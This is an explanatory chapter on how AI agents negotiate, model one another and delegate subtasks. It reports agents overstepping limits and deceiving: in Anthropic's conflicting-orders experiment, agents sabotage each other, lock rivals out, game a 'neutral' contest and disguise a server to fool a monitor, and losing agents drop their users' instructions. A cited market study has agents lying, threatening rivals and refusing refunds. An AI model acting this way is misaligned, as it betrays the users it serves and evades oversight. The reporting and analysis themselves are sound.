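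Agents can also lose money by revealing their own position. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronic devices, vehicles and houses. The buyers had instructions not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did when the seller asked. Some sellers then raised their price above the list price, and the buyers accepted. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), however, buyers did better when they could use a deceptive strategy. Their deal rate rose by 10.6 percentage points, and they generally scored higher on the benchmark.

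Stronger models get better prices when they negotiate with weaker ones. Zhu and colleagues compared negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with negotiations in which GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model replaced one copy. The weaker models paid 1 to 2% more as buyers and received 7 to 14% less as sellers, with an average loss of 9.5% for sellers. These are changes in sale price, so the effect on profit would be larger. If a product costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 9.5% price cut removes nearly half the profit. All of these models are now old, and the gap between two current models could be larger or smaller.

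A test with real goods found a similar advantage. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100 and had a Claude agent buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed them first, and the agents then made deals without consulting them. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of three other runs, Anthropic randomly gave each person either Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

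The people with weaker agents didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as fair, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices those users had set. The choice of model mattered more than the instructions, so a user can't expect to make up for a weak agent by telling it to bargain aggressively.

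Agents also departed from instructions in ways that cost their users money. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, one small Qwen model exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and the other seven models in 0.4 to 4.8%. Agents with generous budgets bargained less, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets that produced the most and the least bargaining. Other agents kept asking for a discount after the seller named its final price, until the negotiation reached the 30-round limit.

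### Three agents with conflicting orders

The agents in those studies knew they were negotiating, but in an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026, agents with incompatible orders had to discover this for themselves. Three instances of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, had to translate the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server). One was told to use Go, another TypeScript and the third Rust. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

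All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disrupted one another's work while protecting their own, and some disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent took away the others' access |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue |
| Truce | All the agents accepted a resolution |
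| Unsettled | The conflict didn't end |

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce.

That figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that capability is separate from cooperation, because a more capable model can also use force sooner. It also suggests that agents do better when they consider how others will react. Many of the agents that made peace recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised in notes, removed the harmful code and asked for a person to intervene.

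In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute themselves by holding a performance contest among the three versions. In one contest, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the backend and abandoned their users' instructions.

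The contest was a good bargain in that every agent accepted it and the likely alternative was more hours of disrupting one another. Only one language could win, so any settlement would have disappointed at least two users. But the users hadn't asked the agents to decide which language to use. Someone who asked for TypeScript may have wanted code that the company's staff could maintain, which a speed test doesn't measure. In their 1996 paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted agents to "faithfully act as our surrogates", and bargaining theory generally assumes that an agent's utility matches its owner's. But the losing agents kept their agreement with the other agents instead of doing what their users had asked.

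Anthropic's definition of a truce covers both asking a person to intervene, which leaves the decision with the users, and holding a contest, which takes it away from them. The 98% rate therefore measures how often the agents made peace, not how often they respected their users' wishes. All the agents in an episode ran on the same model, so we also can't predict from this experiment how Mythos 5 would deal with a more aggressive one.

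Training agents to give way more readily would carry its own risk. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) argues that agents that easily abandon their own task for a group's are more likely to collude on a large scale. Agents that hold to their task too firmly may resort to extreme measures and resist correction. Competitive training could make that worse. Anderson cites a simulated market in which Claude models lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out of Opus 4.8.

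## Modelling what other agents believe and intend

Knowing what the other side wants helps a bargainer, and it can also help agents that share a goal. If the checkout agent can predict what the gateway agent will do, it can write its own code to match without the two exchanging messages. This ability is called theory of mind, after a concept in psychology. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978 when they asked whether chimpanzees attribute beliefs and goals to others.

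### Inferring a goal from actions

Suppose the refunds agent needs the old orders and wants to know whether the records agent will move those first or start with the saved customers. It considers both equally likely. Then the records agent opens the table of old orders. An agent that was moving orders first would do this with probability 0.8, and one that was moving customers first would do it with probability 0.3, because customer records refer to orders. By Bayes' rule, the probability that orders come first is now

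(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73

A second step of the same kind raises the belief in the first goal to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09), or 0.88. Each such step multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.3, about 2.7. A step that is equally likely under both goals doesn't change the odds. If the records agent next takes a step that has probability 0.2 under the first goal and 0.7 under the second, the belief falls to 0.67.

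The second step justifies the full increase in confidence only if it is new evidence. If the records agent's software always opens a table twice, the second opening adds nothing and 0.88 is too high. The calculation also divides belief only among the goals on the list. If the records agent is deleting duplicate orders and that goal is not on the list, the refunds agent may still become confident that the records agent is moving them.

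### "I think that you think"

One way to get the figures 0.8 and 0.3 is to assume that the other agent acts sensibly and work out what it would do under each goal. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) turns this assumption into a planning method called the interactive POMDP, which dates from 2005. A POMDP is the planning problem of a single agent with a partial view of the world. In the interactive version, the agent assigns probabilities to combinations of a state of the world and a model of the other agent, including what that agent believes. Each agent plans for itself, so their goals may conflict.

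Their example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door gains 10, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. A listener hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. An agent that looks one step ahead should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure, because at 90% the expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as for listening. One growl from the left makes it 85% sure that the tiger is there, so it listens again. A second growl from the left makes it 97% sure, and it opens the door on the right.

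A second agent now plays by the same rule. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. Each agent can also hear doors creak, and 90% of the time it correctly hears whether the other opened the left door, the right door or neither. An agent without a model of the other can only assume a fixed chance that a door is opened each turn, but a model lets it work out that the other started with no information and won't open a door until it has heard two growls. On the third turn, the other agent will open a door if its two growls matched, which has a probability of 0.85² + 0.15², or about 0.75.

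If no creak follows, the probability that the other agent opened a door falls to 14%. In that case, the other agent probably heard one growl from each side and is as unsure as it was at the start. An agent in this framework can't observe another's beliefs directly, so it has to infer them from what the other agent could have seen and what it then did.

The other agent may be making the same calculations about this one. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore sort agents by level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, and a level-2 agent has beliefs about models up to level 1. If an agent considers *M* models at each level, planning at level *l* requires solving on the order of *M*ˡ single-agent problems. With ten models, that is about 100 problems at level 2 and 100,000 at level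 5, each of which may be very hard.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation needed by tracking a random sample of states and models, where each sampled model has its own sample of beliefs. This reduces the computation due to the number of possible beliefs, but not the computation due to the number of possible plans.

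The regress must stop at some level because no program can finish an infinite calculation. Perfect prediction also faces a logical obstacle, because an agent would need a complete model of another agent that has a complete model of it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this to the self-reference behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Their agents stop at a fixed level, so they may fail to predict an agent that reasons more deeply.

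Adding levels of reasoning doesn't help if level 0 favours no option. In the game of cents and decimals, suppose a level-0 agent flips a coin. A level-1 agent then does equally well with either format, so neither it nor any higher-level agent has a reason to prefer one. If the level-0 agent instead picks cents 60% of the time, every agent above it should always pick cents. This slight preference is enough for two higher-level agents to coordinate, provided they both assume the same one.

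In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind tried to learn models of other agents from examples instead of calculating them. Their network, ToMnet, observed simulated agents in small grids. One part summarised how an agent had behaved in earlier episodes, another summarised the current episode, and a third used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next. When the researchers moved an object while the observed agent couldn't see it, the network's predictions reflected the agent's outdated belief about where the object was. But ToMnet trained on many similar agents in similar grids, and it learned nothing about agents that read and write code.

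### Why messages can't make an agreement certain

Agents that can talk don't have to guess each other's intentions, but messages can still leave them uncertain. Suppose the checkout and gateway agents have to agree on a time to switch to the new payment provider together, but their messages sometimes get lost. The gateway agent proposes noon but won't switch unless it knows the proposal arrived, so the checkout agent confirms. Now the checkout agent doesn't know whether its confirmation arrived, and if it didn't, the gateway agent won't switch.

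This is the coordinated-attack problem, usually described with two generals who communicate through a messenger the enemy may capture. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses analysed it in the 1980s in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds only one more layer of "knows that", so no finite number of messages can make the fact common knowledge.

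The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some exchange guaranteed that the agents would switch together, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender switches either way. The receiver must then switch even if the message is lost, or the guarantee would fail. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the choice of the exchange that needs the fewest. This argument doesn't rule out an exchange with no messages, but agents that switch without any message haven't agreed on a time.

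Designers usually accept a small risk instead. If one message in ten gets lost, independently of the others, the gateway agent can send its proposal three times and switch at noon whatever happens, and the plan will fail one time in a thousand. The shop could also avoid the problem by keeping the provider's name in a single setting and reading it once for each payment, so that one write to the setting switches both sides.

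### What partners owe each other

Around 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque asked how a team differs from individuals who happen to want the same thing. Drivers in ordinary traffic may take the same road at the same speed, but only drivers in a convoy are driving together. If one driver in a convoy loses sight of the rest, the others should notice and wait.

Cohen and Levesque explain the difference by the members' commitments. Agents with a joint intention mutually believe that the goal has not yet been achieved and that they all want it. Each keeps the goal until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. An agent that privately learns any of these can't just stop work, because it has a duty to tell its partners.

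Suppose the records agent learns that the old provider won't release saved card numbers, which makes the planned move impossible. An agent with only its own goal would stop work without telling the other three agents. If each of them uses 20,000 tokens an hour on code that depends on those numbers, and they don't find out for five hours, they waste 300,000 tokens. A single message would prevent this. The records agent also has a duty to tell the others if it finds that someone has already moved the numbers, or if the shop's owner tells it that the shop will keep its old provider.

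The definition requires mutual belief, which an unreliable channel can't guarantee, so in practice an agent can only try to inform its partners and ask for an acknowledgement. Sending every update would also be wasteful. Milind Tambe's STEAM, a system from the 1990s for teams such as simulated helicopter pilots, weighed the effort of sending a message against the harm of leaving a partner uninformed. If a message uses 500 tokens and a partner's ignorance would waste 50,000, an agent should send it whenever there is more than a 1% chance that its partner doesn't know.

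### Asking language models to think about others

In early tests, language models were better at reading the state of a game than at deciding what to do with a partner. Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Coordination*, took 66 situations from four cooperative games and wrote three multiple-choice questions about each, one each on the state of the game, the partner's intentions or needs, and the best next move. GPT-4-turbo, the strongest model tested, correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the state of the game but less than 40% of those about the best next move.

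Agashe and colleagues also had models play whole games, including Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players can give only a few short hints, so they have to work out why a partner chose a particular hint. GPT-4-turbo averaged 10.33 points out of 25, or 13.33 when it had to interpret its partner's actions before choosing a move. Programs trained specially for Hanabi score about 24 when they play with copies of themselves. But one such program's score fell from 23.66 to 11.33 when it played with an unfamiliar partner. GPT-4-turbo scored 15.00 with the same partner. That comparison used only three games per pair, and the models are now very old.

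Prompting agents to think about others doesn't always improve results. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game without communication. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 63 and all ten agents say 7, the total is too high, but if they all then drop to 6, it is too low. Ten equal whole numbers can't add up to 63, so the agents have to choose different numbers, such as three 7s and seven 6s.

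Riedl ran 200 groups of agents with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had an invented personality, and 200 in which the agents had personalities and were also told to think about what the others might do. The groups in the last set behaved more like teams. Their members settled into more distinct roles, and the combined guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error, which they didn't do in the other two sets. However, the three sets did not differ significantly in how often they found the target. A further analysis suggested that telling agents to think about each other may have helped indirectly by making their contributions more complementary, but this effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

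Reasoning about other agents can even hinder an agent. Agents running on Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length, sometimes got stuck in endless loops, including loops about one another's reasoning. A planner limited to a fixed number of levels of such reasoning would have stopped when it reached the last one.

### Partners that have never met

Agents from different developers may have to work together without practising first, which researchers call zero-shot coordination. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with several small games. In one game, Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. A correct guess gains both players 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can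 also quit for a small reward.

If both players take "on" to mean the same animal, cat or dog, they gain 10. If they disagree, they lose 10. Removing the wall always gives them 5. When the probability of agreement is *p* and Bob always guesses, using the light gives them 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.75. Two strangers have no reason to be that confident, so Alice should remove the wall.

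Hayler and colleagues asked five models to write programs that could play both roles, Alice and Bob. The table gives the average scores when one program played both roles, when the same model wrote the two players' programs separately, and when different models wrote them.

| Model | One program in both roles | Two programs, same model | Two programs, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
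| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Every model did badly with strangers, and only two of the five did reliably well with their own separately written programs. These self-pairing results come from only three pairings per model, so the exact values mean little, but they rule out the general claim that models coordinate well with copies of themselves. Models that chose each move directly instead of writing a program had similar trouble. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 with itself and Grok averaged −0.75, and both had high failure rates in seven of nine games. In Sinishaw and colleagues' games, copies of a model often did better than coin flips when they had to match, but those games had no safe option for an overconfident agent to turn down.

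The models' reasoning shows how the failures happened. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither meaning of the light was better, then chose "on" to mean the cat because it took that to be the usual convention. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant the dog. Both had noticed that a signal was possible, but neither seriously considered that its partner might interpret it the other way.

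Hayler and colleagues largely fixed the problem in this game with a short written rule telling the agents to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. Every pairing of four models then scored exactly 5. The rule did harm in a ten-round version, where partners have time to establish a signal. Grok's score with itself fell from 95.80 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 82.71 to 50, because they chose the safe option in every round.

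Newer models don't all do better at Cat & Dog. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 chose to remove the wall 74% of the time, up from 0% with low effort. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to remove it 11% of the time, even with high effort.

Models did much better when they could test their programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models up to two hours to write a program, test it with itself and revise it, so that it would play well with programs the model had never seen. In Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, the programs beat all the specialised methods on all six kitchen layouts when paired with separately written programs from the same model. On one layout where partners must form a convention as they play, the four models averaged between 155 and 172 points, while the best earlier method averaged 6. Programs by different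 models also worked together, and did best when GPT-6 Astra wrote one and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the other.

Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models might have encountered these kitchens during training. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts, although its programs did well on all of them. The programs also worked well together on two new layouts. Testing and revising the programs seems to have been important, since those written without it were less consistent. Weaker models also did worse. The study didn't include Cat & Dog, so it doesn't show that the newest models have stopped inventing conventions in a single conversation.

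In Hanabi, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored much better with a bot that follows the conventions of a group of human players once the model had read a description of those conventions. Their average rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. The older specialised methods scored less than 6 with that bot, although specialised programs still score higher with each other.

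### Pattern matching or a usable model?

The standard test of theory of mind in children is a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket says she will look there. In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved about three quarters of a set of such tasks. The same year, Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the stories, such as making the container transparent, could lead an earlier model to give the answer that was correct for the original version. Both findings are consistent with the models having learned the usual answers from many similar stories in their training data.

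Passing the test isn't enough for coordination, because an agent also has to choose a different action based on what its partner believes. The strongest evidence that models often fail at this comes from Hayler and colleagues' variations on Cat & Dog. When they renamed the signals "red" and "blue", or translated the rules into German, several models changed how often they played safe, although the payoffs were the same. When they told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall about 5% of the time instead of 75%. It then turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. The model acted as if it and its copy shared a convention, but they had none to use.

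Other experiments also found agents failing to act on what they knew. Cosentino and colleagues' negotiators represented the other side's preferences accurately but made poor use of them. In some of Anthropic's group experiments, agents failed to use facts that only one of them had. Anthropic concludes from these and its other group experiments that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but is not disposed to act on this unless prompted.

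However, some of the models' successes are hard to explain unless the models reason about a partner's choices. In Hint-Guess, another of Hayler and colleagues' games, one player shows a card from its own hand to indicate which of the other's cards is the target. Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 2B, and the hinter, who holds 1A and 3C, shows 3C. That card resembles neither option, but if the target were 1A, the hinter would have shown its own 1A, so the target must be 2B. Models that chose their moves directly did about as well as people and used the same strategies. When models had to write programs to play the game, they used rules such as alphabetical order and did poorly.

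Chirra and colleagues' programs are stronger evidence because they worked with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar kitchens. Some contain explicit code for predicting a partner's responses and detecting when the partner departs from a convention. Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test its programs against while developing them. For practical purposes, this is a usable model of other agents, but the unfamiliar partners came from models with similar training and the same instructions to work well with strangers.

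Agents can coordinate without a theory of mind, so successful coordination alone doesn't show that they have one. In the shared-store experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, pairs of agents read each other's results to solve problems that neither could solve alone. Of the 381 agents that had read another agent's entry, only 21 mentioned any other party in their reasoning. The rest treated the entry as a variable their task had named.

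The evidence suggests that models can reason about their partners but do so unreliably. They do best when they can test their predictions or when the task makes the partner's reasoning hard to ignore, and worst when they can fall back on a plausible convention instead. To find out whether an agent can predict its partners, a developer should therefore vary both the wording of the task and the partner, and check whether the agent still succeeds.

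### Helping and misleading

An agent that can predict what another agent will infer from its actions can also choose its actions to influence that inference. In the earlier example, the records agent could signal that it plans to move orders first by choosing the step with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, which raises the refunds agent's belief in that plan from 0.5 to 0.73. It could use the same calculation to hide the plan, choosing the step with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, which lowers the belief to 0.22.

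Both uses appeared in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, where some agents worked out that their rivals were only following instructions and proposed a truce. An Opus 4.6 agent instead planned to have its Rust server identify itself as the TypeScript server, so that the other agent's monitoring program would leave it running. For this plan, the agent had to predict accurately what the program would check and how it would classify the server. Training agents to predict their partners better would make both the truce and the disguise easier, unless the training also changes how they use those predictions.

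## Breaking a goal into subtasks and delegating them

The checkout agent doesn't need to predict the gateway agent's code if an orchestrator has told them both to use cents. This works only if the orchestrator divides the goal well and gives its subagents, the agents that carry out the parts, the information they need. Researchers studied how to divide goals long before language models existed.

### Replacing tasks with smaller tasks

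Hierarchical task network planning dates from the 1970s. The planner starts with a task, such as "switch provider". A task is primitive if an agent can carry it out directly, and compound otherwise. For each compound task, the planner has one or more methods, recipes for replacing it with smaller tasks. A method can include ordering constraints, such as importing the saved cards before changing the provider setting. Each primitive task has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can carry it out, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the world.

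Suppose the shop's planner has these methods:

| Task | Method | Smaller tasks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Switch provider | Standard | Move saved cards; pay pending refunds; change the provider setting |
| Move saved cards | On closing | Close the old account; import the cards |
| Move saved cards | By agreement | Sign a transfer agreement; import the cards |

The old provider releases the card numbers when the shop either closes its account or signs a transfer agreement. The shop can pay pending refunds only while the old account is open. The planner goes through the tasks in the order in which agents will carry them out, and keeps track of the state as it goes:

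1. It replaces "switch provider" with the three smaller tasks.
2. Moving the cards has two methods, and the planner tries "on closing". Its list is now: close the account, import the cards, pay the refunds, change the setting.
3. It simulates closing the account and importing the cards. Both actions are possible.
4. It comes to the refunds, but the account is now closed. It has no other way to pay them, so this is a dead end.
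5. It backtracks. It cancels the two simulated actions and returns to its last choice, the method for moving the cards.
6. It tries "by agreement". The list becomes: sign the agreement, import the cards, pay the refunds, change the setting. Every action is possible in turn, so this is the plan.

The ordering constraint contributed to the dead end as much as the choice of method did. If the standard method had not fixed the order of the cards and the refunds, the planner could have paid the refunds first and then closed the account. Looser constraints allow more plans, but they also give the planner more orders to search.

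The planner can backtrack easily here because it has only simulated closing the account, but an orchestrator that delegates the closure before considering refunds can't undo it.

### Why some planners never finish

In *HTN Planning* (1994), Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of tasks and methods, whether a workable plan exists. A planner that tries ever larger combinations of methods will eventually find a plan if there is one, but may search forever if there is none. By contrast, a computer with enough time can solve the decentralized planning problem that Bernstein and colleagues studied.

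The proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing symbols with strings of symbols until only letters remain, much as methods replace tasks until only actions remain. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can always decide whether two such grammars have a string in common. Erol, Hendler and Nau turned each grammar into a compound task and let the two tasks run side by side. The preconditions ensure that when one task produces a letter, the other must produce the same letter before the first can continue. A plan exists only if both tasks can produce the same string, so a planner that always gave the right answer would also solve the grammar problem.

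This construction needs methods that can lead back to the same task, so that a plan can grow without limit. It also needs tasks whose steps can interleave. Without either feature, the question becomes decidable:

- If no method ever leads back to its own task, each task has a finite number of decompositions, and the planner can try them all.
- If every method puts its tasks in a fixed order, their steps can't interleave. The planner can then work out, for each task, which states it could lead to from each starting state. Ten yes-or-no facts about the world give 1,024 states, and so about a million pairs of start and end to settle for each task.
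- If each method contains at most one compound task and puts it last, the planner only has to keep track of the current state and the one compound task that remains.

The shop's methods avoid the first two problems. An orchestrator that can split subtasks without limit and run them in parallel risks both, so a developer can set a maximum depth or budget to make sure the splitting ends.

### Managers that learn

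Someone has to write the methods for a task network. In feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1992, a hierarchy of managers instead learns how to divide the work by trial and reward. In their example, the top manager is responsible for a whole maze, each of its sub-managers for a quarter of it, and so on down to single cells. A manager gives a command such as "go east" and rewards the sub-manager if it leaves its region on the east side. The sub-managers learn what the commands mean only from these rewards.

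A sub-manager gets its reward for obeying even if the command was a mistake, and it doesn't know what its manager is trying to achieve. This lets the lower levels learn to move around before the upper levels know where to go. The hierarchy explored the maze more efficiently than a learner without levels. But the same rule trains subordinates to carry out bad orders well. Language-model subagents that know only their instructions have the same problem.

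### How a language-model orchestrator works

An orchestrator that runs on a language model needs no library of methods, because the model can propose a way to split almost any task. But the orchestrator doesn't simulate the steps as a planner does, so nothing guarantees that completing the subtasks will achieve the goal or that one step won't make another impossible.

The orchestrator reads the goal and whatever material it needs, then lists the subtasks and their dependencies. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends dividing work by the information each agent needs, not by the type of work. The agent that writes the shop's checkout page should therefore also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons for the page's design. In one experiment with a separate planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on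 the work itself.

There is less evidence about how finely to split the work. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, varied both the size of the pieces and the share of them that a coordinator passed to a decentralized group. In five of six cases, some intermediate setting beat both full central control and full decentralization. But they tried 13 intermediate settings and only two extremes. If all 15 were equally good, an intermediate setting would score best by chance slightly more than five times in six.

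Next, the orchestrator writes a brief for each subagent. A subagent starts with an empty context, so it has only the information in the brief and whatever it can look up. The checkout agent's brief might tell it to rewrite the page for the new provider, pass amounts as whole cents, leave the database alone, run every payment test before finishing, and report the files it changed and any open problems. A research system that Anthropic described in June 2025 showed why briefs need detail. When the lead agent told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

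The subagents then work at the same time. If their tasks take 8, 10, 12 and 20 minutes, the team needs 20 minutes instead of 50, plus the time the orchestrator takes. Anthropic finds that multi-agent systems still often take longer overall because they do much more computation, and considers thoroughness their main benefit.

Each subagent returns a short report, so the orchestrator doesn't have to read the rest of its work. In one of Anthropic's examples, a subagent reads more than 2,000 tokens of a customer's order history and passes on only the 50 to 100 that matter. But a report can leave out something important, and the orchestrator can't tell unless it checks the subagent's work.

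The orchestrator can check the results itself or give the job to a verification subagent. A verifier can run the shop's tests without knowing how the other agents wrote the code, so it needs only a short brief. Anthropic considers the most significant failure to be declaring success after only one or two tests have run and passed. The company recommends telling the verifier to run the whole test suite and to try inputs that should fail.

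Finally, the orchestrator combines the parts and tests the result as a whole. If the checkout page and the gateway code don't work together, it writes new briefs and repeats the process.

### What delegation costs

In the 2025 research system, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's own test of research questions, the team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. It used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from using nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent.

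Anthropic later reported that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. It also reported that some developers spent months on elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that a better prompt for one agent worked just as well. Newer models start subagents without being told to, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists starting more than a task needs among the behaviours that developers may have to correct.

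### Reporting upward or talking to each other

In the simplest arrangement, subagents communicate only with the orchestrator. Since February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has also let agents work in teams. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a lead agent that delegates work to teammates, who share a task list and can message one another directly.

Suppose the checkout agent discovers that the shop also sells gift cards priced in loyalty points, which have no cents. If it can only report upward, it tells the orchestrator, which then tells the gateway agent. If it can message its teammates, it can tell the gateway agent directly and save a step. But if neither agent tells the orchestrator, the refunds agent will keep working from an outdated brief. Reporting upward is slower and uses more of the orchestrator's context, but it leaves one agent with a complete record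 of what the team has decided.

Anthropic finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A leader can help even when the agents serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) reports that such agents got better results from a shared budget when they had a designated leader and clearly stated priorities.

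### What gets lost on the way down

Briefs often leave out the purpose of a task. Suppose the shop's owner wants a new payment provider because the old one rejects many foreign cards. The orchestrator tells the checkout agent to rewrite the page for the new provider, and the agent preserves a rule that rejects cards from twelve countries. The page passes every test, but customers from those countries still can't pay. One sentence about the owner's reason would probably have led the agent to question the rule.

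Constraints can also get lost in delegation. Suppose the owner has told the orchestrator not to email customers before Monday. The orchestrator leaves this out of the records agent's brief, because moving records seems to have nothing to do with email. But the import tool automatically emails every customer whose card it can't transfer. To know that the constraint mattered, the orchestrator would have needed to know as much about the tool as the subagent would later learn.

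Copying everything into every brief would fill the subagents' contexts, which delegation is partly meant to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to copy the owner's limits word for word into each brief and put the background in a file that any subagent can open. Purposes and limits usually take a few lines, while the history behind them may take thousands.

An orchestrator can also delegate too much authority. Suppose it has a key that lets it issue up to $1,000 in test refunds, and it gives each of its four subagents a key with the same limit. Together, the subagents can issue $4,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. If each then starts four more subagents with the same kind of key, the 20 subagents can issue $20,000. The orchestrator should instead divide its limit, giving each subagent a key for $250 that expires when the task ends. An instruction in the brief to spend no more than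 $250 is weaker, because the payment system doesn't enforce it.

### The arithmetic of many subtasks

Suppose the shop's move has ten necessary subtasks, and each succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If checking catches and repairs four failures in five, each subtask's chance of failure drops from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all ten succeed rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With a hundred subtasks, the chance of success is about 37% with checking and 0.6% without it.

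The calculation applies to briefs too. If an owner sets five conditions, and each has a 95% chance of being passed on at each handoff, all five reach a subagent two levels down 60% of the time.

Splitting the work more finely doesn't improve these odds by itself. If each of the ten subtasks becomes two, and each half succeeds 97.5% of the time, the chance that all 20 succeed is still 60%. Smaller pieces help only if agents succeed at each one more than 97.5% of the time, or if someone can check them more thoroughly.

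Real failures are often correlated. If the orchestrator puts the wrong currency format in every brief, all the subagents will get it wrong. A verifier with the same brief will approve their work, so a check that normally catches four failures in five may catch none of these.

### Large teams that write proofs

The largest successful examples of delegation come from mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The proof contains 29,511 theorems. Work on this scale needs almost perfect checking, because even if each theorem had a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only 5%.

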